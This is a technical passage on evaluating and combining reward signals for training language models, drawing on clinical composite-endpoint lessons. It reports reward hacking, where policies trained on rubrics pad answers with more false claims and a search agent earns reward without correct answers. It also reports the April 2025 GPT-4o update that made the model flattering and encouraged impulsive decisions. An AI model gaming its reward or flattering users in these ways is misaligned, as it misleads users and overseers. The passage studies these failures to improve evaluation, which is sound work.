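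In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine public reward models each pick better and worse responses to the same 8,000 prompts. They then trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one on each model's choices, using direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of responses and does not score new ones during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

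Going by its rating, the best of the nine would beat the untrained starting model in about 55% of votes. Four ended slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of human preferences predicted the final ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. This fits the idea that training steers a model toward whatever its reward model judges badly.

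With only nine data points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. That correlation was also the highest among dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category, so it is probably somewhat too high. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers had chosen popular reward models that already did well on that benchmark, and the narrow range of scores may partly explain the negative correlation.

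The strongest of the nine reward models agreed with people on only 67% of individual pairs, but its ranking of 20 existing chatbots had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Averaging over many comparisons had removed most of its random errors. Across the nine models, however, accuracy in ranking those chatbots had almost no correlation with the results of training. A signal can therefore be good at comparing finished policies from different developers and still be a poor choice for training a new one.

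*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested selection and training separately. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and in most of its categories a reward model must find the one correct response among four. For selection, 113 reward models chose from 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, such as math, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, so the result is weaker evidence about human preferences.

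For the training test, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. The starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 all raised that average to around 60, so within this range a better score made little difference. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different family than the policy or had learned from a different set of prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores then hardly improved the policy. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and apply it to their own policy, instead of downloading the top scorer.

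#### Why accuracy is not enough for training

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still teach slowly. Imagine that it gives three responses to a prompt 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The order is right, but training pushes the policy toward responses that score above its own average, and here nothing is far above the average. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the missing property reward variance. It is the variance of the scores among the responses that the current policy is likely to write to one prompt:

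V = E[(score − average score)²]

They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). If the variance V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. Multiplying all scores by a constant would raise V without adding information, so in the experiments they first put all reward models on the same scale. V then measures how well a reward model separates this policy's responses, compared with responses in general.

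The researchers tested the idea by training a small language model with six reward models, using a seventh, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgment. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement after one pass through the training prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is partly a product of the design, because one of the six was a version of ArmoRM that the researchers had altered to keep its perfect ranking but squeeze its scores together. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy can be a poor guide, but not that it usually is. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the best policies. The best reward model also differed between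 starting policies.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some reward errors help training. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for the best response to a prompt, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else. If the policy produces the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training with these rewards first makes the mediocre response even more common and the best one rarer. Progress can then stall for a very long time. A reward model that gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this stall, although an accuracy test would count that reward as an error.

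They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per pair, again using ArmoRM in place of people. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 for every language model and was sometimes negative. A modified measure, which ignores ranking errors that are unlikely to affect training, usually did better but never exceeded 0.4. Results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. With 13 reward models, each correlation is very uncertain, but it would be surprising for all four to be this low if accuracy were a strong predictor in this setting.

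Frick and colleagues used human votes, a gentler training method and different reward models, any of which might explain why their figure of 0.77 differs from this result. Nobody has yet repeated the larger experiment with human raters. For now, developers can use accuracy on individual responses to reject bad reward models, but they have to train with the rest to find out which ones work.

The same study includes a small experiment with a bundle, in which a language model had to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and obeying a second rule. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, both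 versions tended to work well. The check for each instruction was accurate throughout, so testing each check on its own would not have revealed the difference between the two rewards.

### Few policies and noisy measurements

Human votes are usually the scarcest data. If each win rate in the six-policy example comes from 1,000 votes, its standard error is about 1.6 points. The scatter around the line was 1.7 points, so voting noise could account for most of it. The true relationship might be much stronger than an R² of 0.77 suggests, although six comparisons are too few to confirm this.

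With a larger budget, the developer could run more comparisons or collect more votes on each one. With 20 comparisons instead of six and the same scatter, the threshold effect would fall from 0.35 to about 0.26, and no number of further comparisons would bring it below 0.24. With the same six comparisons but 10,000 votes each, it could fall to about 0.18. More votes per comparison make the line more precise when most of the scatter is voting noise, but the developer still needs more comparisons to find out whether the line holds for other kinds of policy.

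Noise in the signal instead flattens the fitted slope. The signal gains in the example have a standard deviation of 0.19. If each had a standard error of 0.1, the slope would be about 30% too small on average. Because scoring is automatic, a developer can usually solve this by scoring more prompts.

Related policies are harder to deal with because checkpoints from one training run share the same data, starting point and often quirks. Suppose a developer has three runs with ten checkpoints each, and the unexplained parts of the human gains have a correlation of 0.5 within a run. By the usual formula for clustered samples, these 30 comparisons carry about as much information as 30/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 5.5 independent ones. Cross-validation should therefore leave out a whole run at a time, because leaving out a single checkpoint keeps its near-copies in the data and makes the prediction look more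 accurate than it is.

Combining signals adds a risk of overfitting. If a developer regresses human gains on k signals across n comparisons, and none of the signals is related to those gains, the expected R² is k/(n − 1). With six comparisons, that is 0.2 for one unrelated signal, 0.6 for three, and 1, a perfect fit, for five. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* develops models for relating several surrogates to one final outcome, but no model can recover five weights from six data points.

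It is safer to settle the weights first, for example from thousands of individually rated responses, and then test the combined score across policies as if it were a single signal. The test then only has to estimate a slope and an intercept. If the developer changes the weights after seeing the result, the new version needs fresh comparisons, because the old ones are no longer an independent test.

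### Choosing the policies

Developers often have plenty of recent candidates that all look promising, and little else. A set like that has a narrow range and excludes the failures that matter most. For the medical assistant, a more informative set of 20 might look like this, with every policy compared to the current one:

| Kind of policy | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary candidates from separate training runs, new base models and edited system prompts | 8 | Covers the decisions that the developer actually makes |
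| Older or smaller models | 3 | Adds clear losses as well as gains |
| Policies trained on the bundle for increasing lengths of time | 4 | Shows whether the relationship bends |
| Policies with a planted flaw | 5 | Tests for harm that the signals may miss |

Researchers can give a policy many kinds of flaws using only a system prompt. One policy could pad its answers, another could agree with whatever the user believes, and a third could state doses confidently without checking them. The third would show whether the bundle can detect the problem from the earlier example, where clearer explanations came with more made-up doses. Raters judge saved answers, so no patient needs to receive advice from these policies.

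The policies' flaws should be hard to spot, because a policy that writes nonsense gets low marks from every signal and every person, which makes any signal look good. Adding a seventh comparison of this kind to the six above, with a signal change of −1.5 and a win-rate change of −25 points, would raise R² from 0.77 to 0.99, although the signal would be no better at separating serious candidates. The threshold effect would improve much less, from 0.35 to 0.30.

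Planted flaws can also make a signal look worse than it is in ordinary use, since for any bundle, a determined developer can find a flaw that it misses. Developers should therefore report results for the ordinary candidates separately from those for the whole set. If the line fits the ordinary candidates well and a candidate with a planted flaw falls far below it, the developer knows which check to add.

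The policies trained on the bundle should match the planned training in model family, training method and starting policy, because the studies above found that each of these can change the outcome. Including policies trained for several lengths of time may show where human ratings stop rising.

The developer should choose the whole set of policies before looking at any scores, and keep a few later ones out of the regression. The regression line then gives a predicted win rate and 95% limits for each held-out policy before people vote. Even a good line will occasionally predict wrongly, as the myeloma markers did with venetoclax, but if two of the first five policies tested this way fall outside their limits, the limits are almost certainly too narrow.

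## Combining the signals: weights, components and gates

The tests across policies treat a bundle as a single score, so a developer first needs a rule for combining its signals. The choice of rule can determine which policy looks better even when every signal is accurate. Clinical researchers have long dealt with this problem because many trials use a composite endpoint, which counts several kinds of event as one outcome. For example, a heart trial might count a heart attack, a stroke or a death, whichever comes first.

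### Composite endpoints in trials

A composite endpoint produces more events than any of its components, so a trial can be smaller or shorter. But the components may differ in how much they matter, how often they occur and how the treatment affects them.

The DREAM trial enrolled 5,269 adults at high risk of type 2 diabetes. About half took rosiglitazone, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin, and the rest took a placebo. The main outcome was a diagnosis of diabetes or death from any cause. After a median of three years, 11.6% of people on the drug and 26.0% on placebo had reached it, as the DREAM Trial Investigators (2006) report in *Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes*. They write that the drug reduced "the risk of diabetes or death by 60%", which could easily lead a reader to think that it saved lives. The separate results give a different impression:

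| Outcome | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Death | 0.91 | 0.55 to 1.49 |

Over the whole trial, 938 people developed diabetes and 63 died, so the composite result depended almost entirely on diabetes. The data on death are compatible with anything from a 45% fall to a 49% rise. If the drug had tripled the number of deaths, adding about 60 among people without diabetes, the composite would still have favored it by 14% to 26%.

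The investigators sensibly included death because someone who dies can no longer develop diabetes, so a drug that killed people might otherwise appear to prevent the disease. But with so few deaths, the composite offered little protection against that mistake. Diabetes was also close to being a surrogate itself, since most of the diagnoses rested on blood glucose readings during the trial, and rosiglitazone lowers blood glucose.

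Heart failure, which was not part of the composite, developed in 14 people on rosiglitazone and two on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *Diabetes Reduction Assessment With Ramipril and Rosiglitazone Medication* (2010) also reports weight gain and a trend toward more cardiovascular events, partly because of heart failure. *Diabetes treatments and risk of heart failure* links heart failure to rosiglitazone's withdrawal from the market in Europe, India, New Zealand and South Africa in 2010 and 2011.

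DREAM is not unusual. In 2007, Ignacio Ferreira-González and colleagues reviewed 114 cardiovascular trials and found 84 composites with full results for the components. In 45 of them, the components differed considerably both in their importance to patients and in how much the treatment changed them. Treatment reduced deaths by 8% and the least important events by 33%. The minor events were also more common, so they had more influence on the total. In about half of the composites, the combined figure was therefore a poor guide to the effect on any one component, though this does not mean that half of the trials reached the wrong conclusion.

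Components can also move in opposite directions, in which case the total shows only the net result. In the myeloma trial described earlier, venetoclax delayed progression, but more patients died.

### Six rules applied to the same answers

Suppose two policies answer the same 1,000 medical questions. The old policy gives 980 safe answers and 440 clear ones. The new policy gives 900 safe answers and 620 clear ones. For simplicity, assume that clarity is unrelated to safety and that one policy's result on a question is unrelated to the other's.

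| Rule | Old policy | New policy | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the safe and clear percentages | 71 | 76 | New |
| Share of answers that are both safe and clear | 43% | 56% | New |
| Gate on each answer: 0 if unsafe, 50 if safe, 100 if also clear | 71 | 73 | New |
| Ranked comparison: safety first, clarity if tied | 246 wins | 325 wins | New |
| Learned weights: 4 points for safe, 1 for clear | 4.36 | 4.22 | Old |
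| Gate on the policy: safety may fall by at most 1 point | Kept | Rejected | Old |

A physician would probably object to 80 more unsafe answers per 1,000. Yet four of the six rules favor the new policy, including three that treat safety as a requirement or a priority.

**Weighted sums.** A weighted sum is easy to compute, and it rewards partial progress during training, when a policy may rarely do everything right. It also lets gains on one component offset losses on another. With equal weights, one more clear answer makes up for one more unsafe answer, a tradeoff few developers would endorse if it were stated explicitly. In this example, the sum favors the old policy only if safety gets more than 18/(18 + 8) = 69% of the weight.

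**All components required.** Some trials require success on two main outcomes. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, regulators have traditionally wanted a drug to improve both memory test scores and daily functioning. Requiring both prevents a large gain on one outcome from making up for no gain on the other, but it also makes an effective drug less likely to pass. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect, and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both.

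Long lists of requirements cause the same difficulty for reward signals. If each of ten checks correctly passes a good answer 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only about 35% of good answers pass them all. A policy that rarely passes every check also gets little guidance from training. However, the earlier experiment with two instructions showed that giving credit only when both are followed can teach a skill that partial credit does not.

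*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator against several reward models. For each prompt, the method finds the images that no other image beats on every reward, then trains the generator toward them rather than toward fixed targets. Few samples improved on every reward: 48% beat the baseline on both of two rewards, but only 17% beat it on all four. Training on a single reward for matching the text raised that score by 7.3% after 400 steps but lowered a score for human preference by 4.4%.

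**Gates.** Trials often test outcomes in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

A developer can put a gate on each answer or on the whole policy. In the table, the gate on answers gives unsafe answers no reward, but the new policy still scores higher overall because of its clear answers. Only the gate on the policy limits how many unsafe answers it may give. However, this gate has a sharp cutoff. A fall of 0.9 points passes and a fall of 1.1 does not, although sampling error alone could produce that difference. The developer should therefore require the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit, as in the earlier specification for a medical assistant. A rule can also stop a component from adding reward beyond a chosen level, an approach related to work by Ted Moskovitz and colleagues in 2023.

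**Ranked comparisons.** Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed the win ratio in 2012 for trials with outcomes of unequal importance. They compare a patient on the drug with one on placebo, first on death. If neither patient died first while both were in the study, the comparison moves to a less serious outcome, such as time to hospitalization. The win ratio is the number of pairs in which the treated patient did better divided by the number in which the treated patient did worse.

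This method suits language models because two answers to the same prompt make a natural pair. In the example, the new policy wins on 325 prompts and loses on 246, so its win ratio is 325/246 = 1.32. It loses on safety by 98 to 18, but most pairs tie on safety, and among those it wins on clarity by 307 to 148. The method compares safety before clarity within each pair, but a win on clarity counts as much as a win on safety, so a developer who reports the ratio should also report the wins and losses at each step. In training, the method can combine signals on different scales without weights, but it discards the size of each difference.

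**Learned weights.** If past answers have both signal scores and human ratings, a regression can supply the weights. In the table, the weights fitted to physicians' ratings count safety four times as much as clarity, and the old policy scores higher. Fitting weights is usually better than guessing them, but the result depends on which answers were rated. If every rated answer was safe, the regression cannot estimate how much an unsafe answer matters.

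### The surrogate index

The surrogate index of Athey and colleagues is the expected long-term outcome Y for a person with characteristics X and short-term results S:

h(X, S) = E[Y | X, S].

Researchers estimate h from older data that include the long-term outcome. In a new experiment, they calculate the index for everyone and compare its average between the two groups. Athey and colleagues applied this to a job-training program in California. They could estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years using employment during the first year and a half.

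For reward signals, X describes the prompt, S contains all the scores, and Y might be whether a customer's problem stayed solved. The index gives the right average effect if the policies face comparable prompts, the bundle meets Prentice's fourth criterion, and the relationship between scores and outcome is the same in the old and new data, which is a question of calibration. Policy-level tests are still needed. The GLOBE and UK-PBC liver scores also had learned weights, and their predictions for obeticholic acid were wrong.

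Leaving out X can produce misleading weights. Suppose warnings to see a doctor appear mostly in answers to difficult, dangerous questions, which get lower ratings regardless of the response. A regression on scores alone may then give warnings a negative weight, even though adding a warning would improve the answer. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes much of the problem.

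Matching the average effect in one past experiment is not enough either. Margueritte and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, any single variable that the treatment changes can match that effect if multiplied by the right constant. In the earlier example of answers that grew by 50 words and gained 0.2 points, a weight of 0.004 points per word would reproduce the gain exactly but fail for users who want brevity.

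They also object to including patients' initial characteristics in a trial endpoint, partly because someone could use them to manipulate the result. They instead combine only measurements taken after treatment, choosing the combination for which the treatment's effect best matches its effect on the true outcome across different kinds of patient. They report that this predicts better than established methods in simulations and in data from a real experiment. Their objection matters less when comparing policies, since both policies answer the same prompts. But matching the effect separately for different kinds of prompt is still a good idea, since an average can hide differences between groups, as it did with venetoclax.

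### When a rubric rewards more content

Rubrics are weighted sums with many components. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a policy trains on them. The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on medical and science questions that each had their own rubric. An AI grader marked each rubric item as met or unmet, and the reward was the weight of the items met divided by the total weight.

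The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel. They measured how much of the credit for newly met items was unjustified in the opinion of all three:

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
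| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak grader gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, implied something without stating it, or just touched on the right topic. The stronger grader made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in similar proportions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader reached its highest score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger grader kept most of its improvement until the end.

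A better grader did not correct what the rubric left out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader against the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why:

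| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the items rewarding content tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of these items met.

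The rubric weights explain part of this result. Most items rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and few penalized faults.

| Kind of item | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Effect on total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards inclusion | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | 0.902 × 14.9 = +13.4 points |
| Penalizes faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | 0.086 × (−2.0) = −0.2 points |

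Even if the trained model had failed every item about faults, the total would have lost only 0.086 × 51.6 = 4.4 points. It would still have risen by about 9.

Changing the weights alone would not have solved the problem. If the items about faults had carried half the weight, the total would still have risen by about 6.5 points, and they would have needed roughly 88% of the weight to cancel the gain. Scores on these items barely reflected the decline that the judges saw. Items specifically about correctness were met 2.9 points more often after training, although the panel's rating for correctness fell. Items that ruled out particular content were met 6.3 points less often. The rubric probably needed new items for the faults that training introduced, as well as more weight on faults in general.

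An important weakness of the comparison is that the judges' preference for the original model partly reflects their instructions, even if most physicians would agree with those instructions. When judging without a rubric, the models were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also rated conciseness before giving an overall score. All the judges were models. In a separate test on other answers, the panel members agreed with medical and science experts about individual rubric items roughly as well as experts agree with one another, but that does not validate their overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each main configuration only once.

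The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where items about faults account for 22.5% of the weight. The trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points there and by 1.02 on the other questions. This is consistent with the explanation based on weights, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric score during training and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. It can help detect a policy that exploits a weak grader. But since it uses the rubric as its target, it cannot be expected to reveal faults that the rubric omits.

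### Putting components on the same scale

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) looked for reward components that decline while the total rises. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubrics for chat, science and medicine, and sorted the chat items into instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total rose throughout training on chat, but communication style stagnated and scores on the items about conciseness fell steadily. After the researchers removed the part of each component that could be predicted from the other components, what remained of factual reliability and communication style declined.

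A plain average of the five components performed worse than the usual weighted total. Late in training, it gave an average score of 64.8 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 67.4 for the weighted total. When weights are equal, components whose scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. For example, if eight answers to one prompt have accuracy scores between 0.78 and 0.82 and style scores between 0.2 and 0.9, a plain average ranks them almost entirely by style.

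Xia and colleagues therefore standardized each component among the answers to the same prompt before averaging:

standardized score = (score − mean for that prompt) / standard deviation for that prompt

This raised the late score to 72.5. Answers were also shorter by the end, at about 4,500 characters compared with 5,200. The total rubric score rose as fast as before, so slower training does not explain the improvement. On HealthBench, the method did about as well as randomly leaving out some rubric items during training. The medical rubrics already had more even weights, which may be why balancing them helped less.

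Standardizing can amplify noise. If all eight answers are equally accurate and the grader's scores differ only by chance, dividing by the small standard deviation makes those differences as large as real ones. Standardizing also gives a minor component the same influence as a major one, unless the developer adds weights afterwards.

To cover qualities missing from the rubric, Xia and colleagues added a reward model trained on people's preferences. They first subtracted the part of its score that the rubric components could predict, to avoid counting the same quality twice. This gave 79.6 late in training, compared with 78.1 for a simple sum of the rubric and the reward model. The reward model alone gave 77.1, so most of the gain came from the better signal and only a little from the method of combining it with the rubric. Averaging several similar judges, like the three judges of clarity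 earlier, would do less to fill gaps in a rubric.

### Gates in a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a different experience with standardized components. The policy was a small agent that answered questions by searching for information. Its reward added points for correct answers and for using the information the agent found, and subtracted points for the cost of searching, repeated searches and invalid commands.

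With a simple sum of the reward signals, the training reward was about 0.50 at step 1,000, but the share of exactly correct answers on test questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent could earn points for good search habits whether or not its answer was right. Allowing longer responses did not prevent a later collapse.

Verma then made the other components depend on correctness. If F is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, and A is the total for everything else, the reward became

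R = F + F × σ(F) × A,

where σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). A wrong answer gets zero, however well the agent searched. A fully correct answer gets 1 + 0.73A.

In a hypothetical example, a careful search gives a correct answer 27% of the time and has a side score of 0.4, while a quick search is correct 20% of the time and has a side score of 0.5. The quick search scores higher under the simple sum, by 0.70 to 0.67. With the gate, the careful search scores higher, with 0.27 × (1 + 0.73 × 0.4) = 0.35 against 0.20 × (1 + 0.73 × 0.5) = 0.27.

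This gate also removes penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that makes twenty pointless searches and then answers wrongly loses nothing for the searches. For agents that operate websites, Verma recommends always applying penalties for unsafe actions and endless loops, and gating only bonuses such as efficiency. A gate is also of little use early in training if the policy almost never succeeds, because the gate then almost never opens.

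Standardizing each component separately failed in Verma's experiments. He attributes this to correctness losing its priority and to the components being too closely related. This need not contradict Xia and colleagues, who balanced several aspects of answer quality, whereas Verma had one main goal and several side conditions. But the evidence against standardizing is weak. Of four attempts, one crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory, and two have no recorded best score.

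The evidence for the gate is also incomplete. A comparison run without it did worse, but tests that remove individual components are unfinished. Two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8% and 23.1%. This 7.7-point difference is larger than the drop that first revealed the problem with the simple sum, so the size of the gate's benefit is uncertain.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

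In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more flattering. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

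OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.10 points below a candid one, while user ratings score it 0.15 points higher. The flattering answer then wins overall only if user ratings hold more than 40% of the weight. If they start at zero, two changes that each shift 25 percentage points of weight to them would both leave the candid answer ahead when tested separately, but together would put the flattering answer ahead.

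Before release, the update's automated test results looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update because of the positive response from users.

The user trial could not independently check the new signal. OpenAI says that such trials look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the evaluation partly measured what the model had been learning to increase. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave flattering responses higher ratings. OpenAI has since promised to include flattery in its release tests and to let behavior problems block a release even when other results are good. Such a gate on the policy would have been more useful here than another component in a weighted average.

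### Reporting the components

A combined score is still useful for training and for ranking many candidates. Before using it to choose a new policy, a developer should publish or record the following alongside it:

- Each component's weight, its value for both policies, and the change with a confidence interval. Multiplying the weight by the change shows what produced the total, as in the rubric example.
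- How much each component varies among answers to the same prompt. A component with a small weight and a wide spread can decide most comparisons.
- The share of prompts on which the new policy is better on every component, and the share on which it is worse on every component. Ba and colleagues propose both figures because an average can conceal them.
- A limit for each component that must not get worse, set before anyone sees the results. For the medical assistant, this would include the rate of unsafe answers.
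- Some measures that are not part of the reward, such as answer length, the number of false claims, and an overall verdict from people who have not seen the rubric.
- The results under the old weights if the weights have changed. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the policy improved or the scoring became more generous.

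## Shared errors and the effect of stronger optimization

If most of the signals in a set of ten misjudge the same responses, the ten may provide only as much information as two, even though reporting them separately makes them look like ten pieces of evidence. Training makes this worse because it moves the policy toward responses that score well for any reason, including errors the signals share.

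### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose J judges score the same response, and each score equals true quality plus an error with variance σ². Any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of the J variances and the J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(average error) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

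J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.6, five judges are equivalent to 5/3.4 = 1.47 independent judges, and twenty are equivalent to 20/12.4 = 1.61. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this ρ is equivalent to more than 1.67 independent judges.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.92 | 1.47 |
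| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.17 | 2.33 | 1.61 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.67 |

If the errors of ten judges have a correlation of only 0.44, averaging the judges reduces error variance about as much as averaging two judges with independent errors. In the earlier regression example, averaging four judges with independent errors cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance would fall only to 0.70.

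Negatively correlated errors help because one judge tends to underrate the responses that the other overrates. Two judges with ρ = −0.5 count as four independent ones. If one judge overrates long answers, adding a judge that overrates short answers may therefore help more than adding a more accurate judge that also overrates long ones.

A high effective number does not help with something that no judge measures, such as the made-up doses in the earlier example.

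### Correlations among AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tasks were short language puzzles, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each puzzle, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with the majority. In the fourth task, the judges picked the better of two chatbot responses.

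| Task (1,000 items each) | Effective number of nine judges | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier explanation, AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better response, RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first task, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method that did better on one task but worse than a simple majority on another. The best single judge matched or beat the panel, but a developer needs human labels to identify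 that judge.

Using judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between them. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

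Ambiguous sentences are unlikely to be the main cause of these errors, though some errors may be reasonable readings of them. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges. A bigger gap in the evidence is that all four tasks ask for a choice between two or three options. Nobody knows whether judges that grade long medical answers share errors to the same degree.

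Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate pairs of models gave matching wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern, because good models would agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

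Judges also share errors with the policies they grade. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and its answers as the answer key, weaker models looked better than they were, because a mistake counted as correct if the judge had made it too. The effect was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge looked worse than they were.

### What disagreement reveals

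Developers often treat disagreement among judges as a warning and agreement as reassurance. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can fail. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's error on a response is c + u, where c is the same for every judge and u is the judge's own. For J judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

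Disagreement here means the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's mean. The shared part, c, does not appear in the second formula. Two panels of five judges show the consequence:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Panel B | 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The individual judges are equally accurate in both panels. Panel B's judges disagree five times as much, yet their average is far more accurate. A developer who discards responses on which judges disagree will mostly remove errors that averaging would have reduced, and will keep the errors that every judge makes.

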